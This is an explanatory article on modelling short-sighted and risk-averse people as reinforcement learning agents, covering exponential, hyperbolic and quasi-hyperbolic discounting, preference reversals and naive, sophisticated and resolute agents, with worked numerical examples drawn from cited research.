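# Modelling short-sighted and risk-averse people with reinforcement learning, and why such models are hard to calibrate

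## What does it mean to model a person as a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Economists, psychologists and AI researchers also use such agents to model people. But people often choose a smaller reward now over a larger one later, and often prefer a sure sum to a gamble that pays more on average, so an agent that simply collects the most reward will not behave like them.

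A child can have one sweet now, or two if she waits one time step. An agent that models her multiplies any reward one step away by a discount factor, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1. Taking the sweet now is worth 1 and waiting is worth 2γ, so the agent waits only if γ is above 0.5. *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues, 2024) tested this choice with candies. An agent whose reward was the number of candies learned to wait. With γ lowered to 0.3, it took the single candy, because the two later ones were worth only 0.6.

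The model does not determine which γ fits a three-year-old. Coletta and colleagues raise the same problem for children aged two and five, and see no clear way to derive γ from age. Every γ below 0.5 makes the agent take the sweet immediately. The right γ also depends on how long a step lasts. If the modeller divides a two-hour wait into eight quarter-hour steps, the agent waits only when γ is above roughly 0.92, even though the child and the sweets are the same. Calibration means setting a model's parameters so that its behaviour matches a given person or population, and a good model of short-sighted people needs it as much as it needs the right equations.

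### The working parts

A state describes the situation the agent is in, such as "sweet on the table" or "still waiting". In each state the agent chooses an action, here take or wait. The action brings a reward, which is a number (one per sweet), and moves the agent to a next state, sometimes partly by chance. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Researchers call this set-up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

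The return is the first reward, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on, so later rewards count for less. A reward five steps away keeps 95% of its weight when γ = 0.99, but only about 0.24% when γ = 0.3.

A value function gives, for each state, the return that the agent can expect on average from there onwards. For an agent that always picks the best action, the values obey the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

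V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

Here s is the present state, a an action, s′ a possible next state, P the probability of reaching s′ and R the reward for the move. The value of a state is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged by probability, for the best available action. For the child, this is the larger of 1 and 2γ. With this equation, the agent never has to search through whole futures, because the value of the next state already sums up everything after it.

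Real people do not pick the best option every time, so modellers usually replace the "max" with a softmax rule. If Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, the probability of choosing a is proportional to e raised to the power bQ(s, a), where b is choice consistency. (Many of the papers call this β, which economists use for something else.) At γ = 0.3, taking the sweet has a value of 1 and waiting has a value of 0.6. With b = 0 the agent is equally likely to choose either; with b = 1 it takes the sweet about 60% of the time, and with b = 10 about 98%. As b grows without limit, the probability of choosing the higher-valued action approaches 1.

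### Subrational by whose standard?

An agent is subrational when its choices differ from those that would maximise expected reward under the modeller's reward function. Liu, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2022), in *Limited or Biased*, apply the word to investors and distinguish random errors, which come from limited information and computing power, from biases, which push choices the same way every time. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, use a stricter test, calling a person irrational if their way of planning produces a policy worth less than the best one for at least one reward function. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) measures the shortfall by adding up the value an agent loses over a whole run of choices.

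Applying any of these yardsticks requires first fixing a reward function and a discount factor, γ. A myopic agent gives later rewards little or no weight, either because its γ is low or because it plans only a few steps ahead. In Chan and colleagues' random test environments, γ is 0.99, and the myopic person plans with a lower value. But an agent with γ = 0.3 that takes the single sweet has maximised its own discounted return, so it is subrational only when judged by a different γ that someone else chose.

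Decision theory gives little reason to think that a low γ is a mistake in itself. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that a reward function and discount factor can reproduce an agent's preferences if and only if those preferences meet five conditions. Four are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern: the agent can compare any two prospects; its preferences do not run in circles; mixing two options with the same third one, at the same odds, does not change which is better; and for any option ranked between a better and a worse one, some mixture of those two is exactly as good. The fifth is that putting the same step in front of two possible histories shrinks the difference in value between them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, which can depend on the step. None of the conditions favours a γ of 0.99 over one of 0.3, so an agent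 with a constant, low γ can meet all five.

A model can pass a test of coherence without describing people. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that nobody had established fixed discounting as a model of human preferences, and gives the example of someone walking on a cliff with three parallel paths. The walker's preferences look ordinary, but no fixed discount factor γ can reproduce them in a model with one state per path.

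Risk aversion means preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, and much of it is coherent too. Suppose the reward is the square root of the number of sweets, so each extra sweet adds less than the one before. One sure sweet is worth 1. A coin toss for four sweets or none is also worth 1 (half of √4), although it yields two sweets on average. Being indifferent between them is optimal if the modeller defines the reward as the square root, but the same behaviour is a mistake if the modeller defines it as the number of sweets, because taking the sure sweet then gives up one sweet on average.

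Some caution cannot be modelled this way. Bowling and colleagues connect risk-averse objectives with the axiom about mixing in a third option. If a person's caution breaks that axiom, no reward function can make their choices maximise expected reward. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person is making a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and lists risk aversion among four major challenges to it.

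### Where a bias can sit

Chan and colleagues alter the Bellman equation one piece at a time, which shows where a modeller can put a bias. One such place is the reward. They replace a gain r with log(1 + r), which compresses large amounts, and a loss with −λ log(1 + |r|), where λ, loss aversion, is how many times more a loss weighs than a gain of the same size.

The modeller can also change how the agent weights time, by lowering the discount factor γ, cutting off planning after a set number of steps, or changing the shape of the discounting. Liu and colleagues gave their myopic investor a γ of 0.1 and their rational investor a γ of 0.99, in a simulated market with one decision a minute. For the myopic investor, a profit three minutes away therefore counted for a thousandth of an immediate one. They then tested both on a day when the price rose steadily except for a temporary 1% drop in the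 middle. During the drop, the myopic investor placed 0.41 buy orders for every sell order, compared with 0.94 for the rational investor, and it finished the day well behind. This looks like panic selling, but the γ of 0.1 was not estimated from real investors' trades.

Two kinds of bias about chance are easy to confuse. A person may know that a prize has a 1% chance and still weight it as if it were 5%, a bias that psychologists have documented at length. Or the person may believe the wrong odds. Chan and colleagues model optimists by inflating the probability of good outcomes, and people with an illusion of control by making the world in the model more predictable than the real one. Both kinds of bias alter P in the equation, and a single choice may not be enough to tell them apart. In practice they differ because experience can correct a false belief, but a person who already knows the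 odds can go on weighting them oddly.

A bias can also be part of the learning rule, the procedure by which an agent revises its estimates. A typical rule moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards the latest result, so a high α makes the agent forget older experience quickly. Ceren (2018), in *Optimal Decision-Making in Mixed-Agent Partially Observable Stochastic Environments via Reinforcement Learning*, used this to model forgetfulness and added "spillover", in which a success or failure in one place also changes the estimates for places nearby. The model also included a distorted weighting of probability. The people modelled played a game in which they steered a drone past another drone and judged their chances of reaching the goal unseen. Ceren fitted the model's parameters to some of these judgments and used it to predict the rest.

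The remaining part of the model is the policy, which includes softmax noise. Softmax treats each choice as independent of earlier ones. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of somebody who has walked to work by route A four days running although route B is shorter. A softmax model with a known reward still predicts B on the fifth day. Their alternative assigns probabilities to whole policies instead of single trips, so four days of route A count as evidence of a habit. Adjusting the softmax parameter b also does not always make up for failing to identify a person's actual bias. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that, in simulations, fitting b improved guesses about the rewards of myopic people but not those of optimists.

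### Who wants such models

Which part of the model contains the bias matters most to someone who wants to change the person's behaviour. *Modeling Mobile Health Users as Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2022) describes a physical-therapy app whose user gets a reward of 10 for a healed shoulder, −1 for each exercise session and 0 for giving up. A session brings progress with probability 0.6. Under the paper's formula, if a user is two steps short of the goal and has a discount factor γ of 0.6, persisting is worth about +1.8, so the user exercises. If γ is 0.1 instead, the value falls to −0.7. If γ stays at 0.6 but the user believes that a session works only one time in ten, the value falls to −2.2. Both of these users skip the session, so their behaviour looks the same in the app. But close to the goal, the best policy for the app is to make the future more vivid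 to the myopic user and to show the underconfident user graphs of progress.

*Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, treats the person as a perfect planner with a "maladapted" problem, in which γ is so low or the burden so heavy that the best plan never reaches the person's own stated goal. This is a sensible way to define "subrational", since the standard is the patient's own goal.

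Economists want artificial households and investors so they can test policies and study markets in simulation. The choice of bias also affects these results. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, investors who made random errors improved liquidity (the ease of trading without moving the price), while myopic investors reduced it. Chan and colleagues are interested in a third use, in systems that infer what people want from what they do. Such a system must distinguish a driver who moves into a slow lane because they like it from one who failed to look ahead.

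### Three obstacles

Coletta and colleagues name three difficulties in using reinforcement learning directly to model people. The first is designing a reward function that produces human behaviour. In their example, the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. An agent rewarded in dollars learned to accept any split, but people often refuse offers below 30%. A modeller can add a term for fairness, but must then decide how heavily to penalise each dollar of unfairness, and how that penalty should vary between people.

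The second is the amount of data and training an agent needs before it performs reasonably. How much of a problem this is depends on the setting. Liu and colleagues could generate as much experience as they liked in a simulated market, but none of it came from people, and records that identify individual investors are usually proprietary. A health app has much less data to work with. It would have to infer the eleven unknown numbers in Nofshin and colleagues' simple model of a patient from tens to hundreds of interactions.

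The third is that people have time-inconsistent preferences, meaning that their ranking of two future options can reverse just because time has passed. Liu and colleagues describe somebody who takes $10,000 today over $11,000 in a week, but who would wait the extra week if both payments were a year further off. No fixed γ can produce this reversal. If both options in the sweets example are delayed by t steps, the comparison becomes γᵗ against 2γᵗ⁺¹, and cancelling γᵗ leaves 1 against 2γ, as before. Discount functions of other shapes allow reversals, but they break the step-by-step logic of the Bellman equation. Liu and colleagues accept the evidence for reversals but still gave their myopic investor an ordinary low γ, because the known workaround would have meant training many agents with different discount factors and blending the results.

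## How can short-sightedness be built into an agent?

To build a short-sighted agent, a modeller has to choose its discount function, d(t), which is the weight on a reward t steps away. Discount functions differ in shape as well as steepness, and the shape affects how an agent chooses between $1 after t days and $1.10 a day later. Some agents make the same choice for every t, while others take the dollar today but wait for the $1.10 when both payments are a year away. Many people choose the second way when the sums are larger.

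### Exponential discounting

In 1937, the economist Paul Samuelson introduced a model with a constant discount rate. Standard reinforcement learning still uses one, giving a reward t steps away the weight d(t) = γᵗ. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ) over all future steps. Researchers call this sum the effective horizon because it is roughly how far ahead the agent looks: 2 steps for γ = 0.5, 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Rewards at or beyond the horizon still count. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight. *Why wait?* (2026) notes that researchers also often read γ as the probability, at each step, that the interaction continues. A low γ therefore need not mean impatience in the everyday sense.

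As with the sweets, an exponential agent's choice does not depend on the delay t. It waits for the $1.10 whenever γ is above 10/11, or about 0.909, so an agent with γ = 0.9 takes the earlier dollar whether it is due today or in a year.

Lowering the discount factor γ shortens an agent's horizon, but a low γ and a high γ can lead to the same choice. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) give an agent a choice of two branches. The left branch pays 10 at once. The right branch pays nothing at first, then pays 50, then takes 50 away, so it is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only if γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Agents with γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 both value the right branch at 4.5 and go left, the first because it barely counts the 50 and the second because it counts the later loss almost in full. A modeller who sees somebody take the 10 therefore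 cannot tell from that choice whether the person is very short-sighted or rather far-sighted.

### A fixed planning window

The modeller can also give every reward up to n steps away a weight of 1, and every later reward a weight of 0. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, call this bounded planning. It suits a person who plans carefully for the next ten days and ignores anything after that.

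Suppose n is 10 days and the window moves forward with the agent. Offered $1 in ten days or $1.10 in eleven, the agent prefers the $1, because the $1.10 lies outside the window. A day later both payments are inside it at full weight, and the agent prefers the $1.10. This reversal is the opposite of the one this literature tries to explain, in which people are patient while both payments are distant and become impatient as they get closer.

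### Hyperbolic discounting

To get the human direction, the discounting has to slow down as the delay grows. The hyperbolic function does this:

d(t) = 1 / (1 + kt)

Here k sets how steep the curve is. With k = 1 per day, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The choice between $1 and $1.10 depends on the one-step ratio, d(t + 1)/d(t), which is the fraction of a reward's value that remains after one more day of waiting. This ratio is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after one day, 10/11 after nine days and 366/367 after a year.

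The agent waits if 1.10 times the ratio is more than 1, so the ratio must be above 10/11. If the dollar is available today, the $1.10 is worth 0.55 and the agent takes the dollar. If the dollar is nine days away, the agent is indifferent, and if it is ten or more days away, the agent prefers to wait. With the payments 365 and 366 days away, the dollar is worth 0.00273 and the $1.10 is worth 0.00300. Both values are tiny, but the agent only compares them with each other, so it still waits.

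For other values of k, the switch comes at day 10 − 1/k, so an agent with k = 0.2 switches on day 5. Hyperbolic discounting doesn't always produce a reversal, because an agent with k below 0.1 waits even today and never switches.

The example is adapted from *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019), in which a stranger offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) reduced the amounts to $1 and $1.10. The arithmetic is the same, but Fedus and colleagues point out that human discount rates vary with the size of the reward, and that the reversal might not appear over a single dollar.

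When two agents' discount curves have different shapes, it is also not obvious which agent is more short-sighted. Moghimi and colleagues compare a hyperbolic agent (k = 1) with an exponential one (γ = 0.8) in a small grid world. Given a choice between an average reward of 20 at step 1 and 35 at step 3, the exponential agent waits for the 35 and the hyperbolic one takes the 20. But when the choice is between 20 at step 7 and an average of 35 at step 11, the exponential agent takes the 20 and the hyperbolic one waits.

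### Quasi-hyperbolic discounting

The economist David Laibson popularized a simpler form in the 1990s. Its weights are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, where δ is an ordinary per-step discount factor, equivalent to γ elsewhere, and β is present bias, an extra discount on all later rewards.

With β = 0.7, δ = 0.99 and again one step a day, the $1.10 tomorrow is worth 1.10 × 0.7 × 0.99, or about $0.76, so the agent takes the dollar today. When both payments lie in the future, β multiplies both and cancels out. The agent then compares 1 with 1.10 × 0.99, or about 1.09, and waits for the $1.10.

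All the extra impatience therefore applies to the first step, where the ratio is 0.69. After that, the ratio stays at 0.99. In principle, a modeller could use this to tell the two forms apart. If the choice is between $1 in three days and $1.10 in four, the hyperbolic agent with k = 1 still takes the dollar, while this quasi-hyperbolic agent waits.

Economists like the form mainly because they can solve models that use it. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), it approximates the hyperbola in discrete time and keeps the mathematics tractable. It also predicts that agents with these preferences who foresee their own reversals save less than agents who discount exponentially.

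The table compares the four functions, with one step per day. The parameter values are illustrations, not estimates from people.

| Discount function | Weight after 1 day | After 10 days | After 365 days | $1 today or $1.10 tomorrow | The same choice a year away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.35 | almost 0 | takes $1 | takes $1 |
| Planning window, n = 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | waits | indifferent |
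| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.003 | takes $1 | waits |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, δ = 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.02 | takes $1 | waits |

### The evidence for a hyperbola

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz showed that exponential discounting is the only kind under which preferences between future rewards never reverse merely because time has passed. So if people's preferences reverse in this way, their discounting is not exponential. The case for hyperbolic discounting comes largely from the psychologists George Ainslie and James Mazur. Fedus and colleagues cite their work, from the 1970s onwards, among the evidence that humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons all discount hyperbolically.

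Mazur's adjusting-delay procedure can distinguish exponential from hyperbolic discounting. The experimenter offers a small reward after a fixed delay and a larger one after a delay that is varied until the animal picks both equally often. Suppose the larger reward is twice the size, and the animal will wait one second for it when the small reward is immediate. If the small reward is then delayed by ten seconds, an animal that discounts exponentially will wait eleven seconds for the large one, because doubling the reward is always worth one extra second of waiting. An animal that discounts hyperbolically (k = 1 per second) will wait twenty-one. As the delay to the small reward grows, the gap between the two delays stays constant under exponential discounting but widens under hyperbolic discounting.

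The hyperbola is not settled, though. A preference reversal rules out the exponential curve but doesn't show which curve should replace it, since quasi-hyperbolic agents reverse too. If discount rates depend on the size of the reward, no single k describes even one person. Fedus and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have disputed the hyperbola's accuracy. An agent with no impatience can also produce the same curve if it is unsure how likely it is to survive the wait.

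Hyperbolic discounting is also awkward to compute with. The weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, … sum to infinity, so an agent assigns infinite value to earning one unit a day forever and cannot rank it against earning two. Skalse and Abate avoid this by mostly assuming tasks that end. The standard Bellman equation also fails, because it uses a single γ, while the hyperbolic one-step discount ratio changes over time. Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, regard this failure as structural and propose a method that does not use the recursion.

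### Making a hyperbola out of exponentials

A modeller can still use the Bellman equation by running it many times, with a different discount factor each time. Take two exponential agents, one with γ = 0.5 and one with γ = 0.99, and average their weights. On its own, the first would always take the dollar and the second would always wait a day for the $1.10. The averaged weight falls from 1 to 0.745 over the first day, so the pair takes the dollar today. Between days ten and eleven, the averaged weight falls by only about 1%, because almost all of the remaining weight comes from the patient agent. The pair therefore waits when the choice is ten days away, reversing its preference even though neither agent would do so alone.

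With a continuous range of discount factors, the average becomes an exact hyperbola:

∫₀¹ (1/k) γ^(1/k − 1) · γᵗ dγ = 1 / (1 + kt)

The first factor is the weight given to each γ. The exponents of γ add up to 1/k + t − 1. The integral of that power from 0 to 1 is 1/(1/k + t), and multiplying by 1/k gives 1/(1 + kt). For k = 1, every γ has equal weight, so the result is the plain average of γᵗ between 0 and 1, which is 1/(1 + t). For k = 0.05, the weight is 20γ¹⁹, which is concentrated near 1, as expected for a patient agent.

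Since a return is a sum of rewards multiplied by discount weights, the same averaging works on values. A policy's value under hyperbolic discounting is the weighted average of its values under each γ. Each of those values satisfies an ordinary Bellman equation, so ordinary algorithms can learn it.

Fedus and colleagues built this into a neural network with shared layers and a separate output for each of a limited number of γs, replacing the integral with a sum. (Zeb Kurth-Nelson and David Redish had done something similar in 2009, with a population of small agents that voted.) Learning becomes unstable as γ nears 1, so the network leaves out the highest values. As a result, the weights it gives to future rewards eventually fall faster than a true hyperbola.

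They first tested it in Pathworld, where the agent makes a single decision about which path to follow. Path number i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i. In each round the environment draws a per-step risk of dying that the agent cannot see. Averaged over these hidden risks, the chance of surviving t steps is 1/(1 + kt), with k = 0.05, so hyperbolic values are correct by design. The multi-γ agent estimated them with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best agent with a single γ. An agent with γ = 0.975 did pick the best path, but its values did not follow the hyperbolic curve: it overrates a 16-step path with a reward of 4 (2.67 instead of 2.22) and would rate a 100-step path with a reward of 10 at less than half its correct value.

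This advantage depended on having the right k as well as the right family of curves. The error rose to 0.493 when Fedus and colleagues doubled k, and to 0.814 when they halved it, which is worse than the best single γ.

They then added the method to Rainbow, a strong game-playing agent, and it beat the original on 14 of 19 Atari games. But a second version that learned the values for all the γs and acted on only one of them did nearly as well. So the improvement came from the extra predictions, which seem to help the network learn a better internal description of the game, and not from hyperbolic choices. Multi-horizon learning is therefore a useful training technique, but these results are not evidence that a hyperbolic agent plays better or more like a person.

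Moghimi and colleagues object that this agent does not pursue any single fixed objective, because it recomputes its averaged values at every step as if that step were the first. Their version keeps track of elapsed time and shifts weight towards the higher γs as the game goes on, so it follows the plan that was best at the outset. It outscored the earlier version on 39 of 50 Atari games, with a median gain of 18%. Higher scores don't show that the agent is a more realistic model of people, and keeping to the first plan is only one of several ways to handle a reversal.

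### Many discount factors in the brain

Animal brains may do something like this averaging. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) trained mice to associate four odours with water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. They recorded dopamine neurons, which respond more strongly to an odour that signals water sooner. Some neurons responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while in others the response faded gradually as the delay increased. Across 50 neurons, the average discount factor was 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. An exponential curve fitted the individual neurons better than a hyperbolic one, as expected if the hyperbola appears only when the brain combines their responses.

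The researchers also recorded 43 of the neurons in a second task, in which the mice moved along a virtual track towards a reward. A neuron's discount factor in one task correlated with its discount factor in the other (r = 0.45), so the factor seems to depend partly on the neuron and not just on the task.

In *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024) measured dopamine release in three parts of the rat striatum, a region involved in choosing actions, after tones that announced a reward in 0.6, 3 or 12 seconds. Discounting was fastest in the dorsolateral part, which deals with brief movements, and slowest in the ventral part. The order was the same whether they fitted exponential or hyperbolic curves. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* describes one dopamine neuron in monkeys whose activity fits a discount factor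 of γ = 0.66 and another that fits γ = 0, meaning that it tracked only the immediate reward.

Neurons with different discount factors could supply the mixture, but it is much less clear whether the mixture causes preference reversals. Masset and colleagues found no correlation between the neurons' discount factors and the mice's licking before the water arrived. Mohebi and colleagues leave open how the brain arbitrates between horizons, and whether growing impatience near a reward comes from the short-horizon circuits taking over. These neurons also discount too quickly to explain by themselves how a person compares payments a year apart. At a discount factor of 0.56 per second, a reward ten seconds away keeps 0.3% of its weight.

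### Horizons that adapt to the task

In the averaging method, the modeller fixes the mixture in advance. Work from 2026 lets the agent adjust it. Samiei and colleagues first showed why that might help, using simulated grids. When an agent had to collect 40 scattered items, the best effective horizon was 16 to 32 steps. When it had to reach a distant goal past patches of lava, anything from 32 to 512 steps worked well. The best horizon was 128 steps in a third task, which combined small rewards in four rooms with a large prize that disappeared after a time.

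They then trained ten learners side by side, each with its own γ, and a small network that weighted them according to the agent's current position. As the tasks changed, the combined agent kept scoring close to the best single γ. But the network did not reliably find the right horizon. In five of the runs on the third task, it put most weight on discount factors that did worse on their own. *Q(γ_H)* (Albelaihi and Altahhan, 2026) uses a simpler signal. Its agent relies on short-horizon values when there is high uncertainty about which action is best, and shifts to long-horizon values as that uncertainty falls. The gains were largest in tasks where the reward comes long after the actions that earned it.

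Both methods search for the horizon that earns the most reward. A modeller of short-sighted people often needs a horizon too short for the task, which neither method would select, so the modeller still has to get it from data about people.

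## What does an agent do when its preferences change as time passes?

A hyperbolic agent with k = 1 prefers $1.10 in eleven days to $1 in ten days. Ten days later, it prefers the $1, which it can now take immediately. The discount function gives the agent's preference on each day, but doesn't determine which preference the agent will act on or whether it foresaw the change.

Strotz's result is that only exponential discounting avoids such reversals. If the ratio between consecutive weights, d(t + 1)/d(t), changes with t, some pair of rewards will make the agent switch. The ratio must therefore be constant, and a weight that starts at 1 and is multiplied by γ at each step is γᵗ.

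The Bellman equation fails for the same reason. It computes today's value from tomorrow's, which only works if the agent weighs later rewards in the same proportions on both days. Tomorrow, the hyperbolic agent will give the next three rewards weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, but today it gives the same rewards weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Multiplying the first list by a single γ can't produce the second. Tomorrow's value is therefore wrong for today's decision, and the agent may make a choice tomorrow that it would object to today.

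### Three agents at a gym

Skalse and Abate illustrate the disagreement with a gym. At the door, an agent can go home, for a reward of 0, or buy a membership, for −1. Once it has bought the membership, it can go home (0) or exercise (−16), and if it exercises, it enjoys the benefits a step later (+30). With a discount function of 1/(1 + t), the whole plan is worth this much at the door:

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1

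That is better than going home. But once the agent has bought the membership, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

A resolute agent sticks to the plan that was best at the start, so it buys the membership and exercises. A naive agent works out a new best plan in every state and takes its first step, without foreseeing that it will abandon the plan. It buys the membership and then goes home, which is the worst of the three outcomes when judged at the door. A sophisticated agent picks the best action given what it will do later. It foresees that it would not exercise, so it never buys the membership.

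All three types of agent have the same reward and discount functions. Skalse and Abate prove that the three types behave identically under exponential discounting, so there is no need to distinguish them in standard reinforcement learning.

The sophisticated agent would like to be able to commit itself in advance. A contract that forced it to exercise would raise the value of its visit from 0 to 1, so at the door it would give up any amount of value up to 1 for the contract. The naive agent would give up nothing, because it expects to exercise anyway. *Teaching Precommitted Agents* (Eshwar, 2025) gives deadlines and savings plans as everyday examples of such commitment devices. Many papers call the resolute agent "precommitted", whether or not it has such a device.

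Sophistication doesn't always determine a single policy either. Suppose exercising costs 15 instead of 16. After buying, the agent is indifferent between exercising and going home, since −15 + 30/2 = 0. At the door, buying is worth 1.5 if the agent will later exercise and −1 if it will go home, so whether it should buy depends on how it will break the tie. Both resulting policies are sophisticated. Skalse and Abate prove that such cases exist and resolve them by having the agent choose between tied actions with equal probability. Here, that makes buying worth 0.25, so the agent buys.

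### Four days to write a report

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) studies people who must do a task exactly once and can choose when. In one of its examples, a student has to miss a film to write a report, and the films get better each week. Coletta and colleagues turned this into a four-day task. The student loses 1 unit of reward for missing the film on day 1, 2 on day 2, 4 on day 3 and 7 on day 4. They receive 14 units for the report on day 4, whichever day they wrote it.

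A student with no present bias writes on day 1, when it costs least. Suppose instead that the student has quasi-hyperbolic preferences with, for illustration, β = 0.4 and δ = 1. On the first three days, the 14 lies in the future whatever the student does, so it cancels out. The student compares the full cost of writing today with 0.4 times the cost of writing later.

| Day | Cost of writing today | What the naive student expects if she waits | What the sophisticated student expects if she waits |
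|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | to write on day 2, at 0.8: waits | to write on day 2, at 0.8: waits |
| 2 | 2 | to write on day 3, at 1.6: waits | to write on day 4, at 2.8: writes |
| 3 | 4 | to write on day 4, at 2.8: waits | already finished |
| 4 | 7 | no time left: writes | already finished |

On each of the first three days, the naive student plans to write the report the next day, so she ends up writing it on day 4 and missing the best film. The sophisticated student reasons backwards. She knows that on day 3 she would put the report off, because 4 is more than 2.8. If she doesn't write it on day 2, she will therefore end up writing it on day 4, so she writes it on day 2. Knowing this, she can wait on day 1.

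A resolute student with the same β also writes on day 2, because that was her best plan on day 1. So a modeller who sees a student write on day 2 can't tell whether she foresaw her weakness or doesn't have that weakness.

The date is also weak evidence about β. The table's pattern holds for any β between about 0.29 and 0.5. With β = 0.2, the sophisticated student is more impatient but writes earlier. She foresees that she would put the report off on both day 2 and day 3, so her alternative to writing on day 1 is writing on day 4. On day 1, she discounts the cost of writing on day 4 to 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, which is still more than the cost of 1 for writing immediately. She therefore writes on day 1, as a student with no present bias would.

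O'Donoghue and Rabin found that foresight helps with unpleasant tasks but makes things worse with pleasant ones. Suppose the student has a ticket for one film, and the films on days 1 to 4 are worth the same numbers to her, 1, 2, 4 and 7. With no present bias she waits for day 4. With β = 0.4, the naive student plans to do the same, but on day 3 she gives in, because 4 now beats 0.4 × 7 = 2.8. The sophisticated student foresees that she would give in on day 3. On day 2, waiting would therefore get her only the day 3 film, worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so she would go that day, for 2. On day 1, waiting would get her only the day 2 film, worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so she goes to the first film, which is worth 3 less than the one the naive student sees. A modeller who gets β right but guesses wrongly about foresight can therefore be wrong about who acts first.

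### Computing what the student will do

Coletta and colleagues say it is unclear how to modify standard reinforcement learning algorithms, which rely on the Bellman equation, to produce such behaviour, and give this as a reason to train the agent on a language model's answers instead. The student they simulated with reinforcement learning had γ = 1 and no present bias, so it wrote on day 1. But a small change to the standard method can make it procrastinate.

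For a naive student, the modeller first solves the ordinary problem with discount factor δ. This gives the best achievable value, V*(s′), of each next state. The student then takes the action with the highest value of

r(s, a) + βδV*(s′)

averaged over the possible next states if chance plays a part. On day 1, writing is worth −1 + 0.4 × 14 = 4.6. Waiting is worth 0.4 × 12 = 4.8, because V* assumes that she will write on day 2. So she waits, and the same formula makes her wait on days 2 and 3.

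For a sophisticated student, the modeller replaces V* with the value of what she will actually do, working backwards from the deadline. The modeller finds her action on day 4, records its value using the ordinary δ, uses this value to find her action on day 3, and so on. On day 2, writing is worth −2 + 0.4 × 14 = 3.6. Waiting would be worth 4.0 if she wrote on day 3, but it is worth only 2.8 because she will write on day 4.

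Economists treat this as a game between the person's successive selves, and call the solution a subgame perfect equilibrium. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, define it as a policy that no present self can improve on if the future selves follow it. This approach also works for a hyperbolic discount function, or any other, if there is a deadline. The modeller must then keep track of the whole sequence of future rewards instead of a single value, because each self weights the sequence differently.

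An agent can also learn without being given a model of its environment. Ordinary Q-learning estimates, by trial and error, the value Q*(s, a) of taking an action and then behaving optimally under exponential discounting. Eshwar shows that the quasi-hyperbolic value is a simple mixture:

(1 − β) r(s, a) + βQ*(s, a)

He proves that an algorithm based on this converges, and that the best plan for a resolute quasi-hyperbolic agent is to take one impatient step and then follow the ordinary exponential policy forever. In his test, with β = 0.3, a shopkeeper with room for two items and nothing in stock should order one item on the first day and two whenever the shelf is empty after that. A naive shopkeeper treats every day as the first, so he keeps ordering one. The same learned values can therefore be used to model both a resolute agent and a naive one.

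Coletta and colleagues are mistaken about naive agents, because standard Q-learning with one extra line of arithmetic produces procrastination. The four-day task is easy with sophisticated agents too. Their doubt is more reasonable when there is no deadline, because the agent then has no last day to reason back from.

### Sophistication without a deadline

Eshwar, Motwani and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, illustrate the difficulty with a two-state example. In state 2, the agent collects 17 and returns to state 1. In state 1, it can go directly to state 2 for no reward, or take 2 now with only a 50% chance of moving to state 2. Present bias β is 0.5 and δ is 0.8.

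If the agent's later selves will always go directly, its best action today is to take the 2, which is worth 19.0 compared with 18.9. But if its later selves will always take the 2, it does slightly better today by going directly. Neither rule is stable, because the present self does better by breaking it. The stable policy is to toss a coin in state 1, which makes both actions worth exactly 18. A naive agent takes the 2 every time, expecting 19.0, and gets less than 17.

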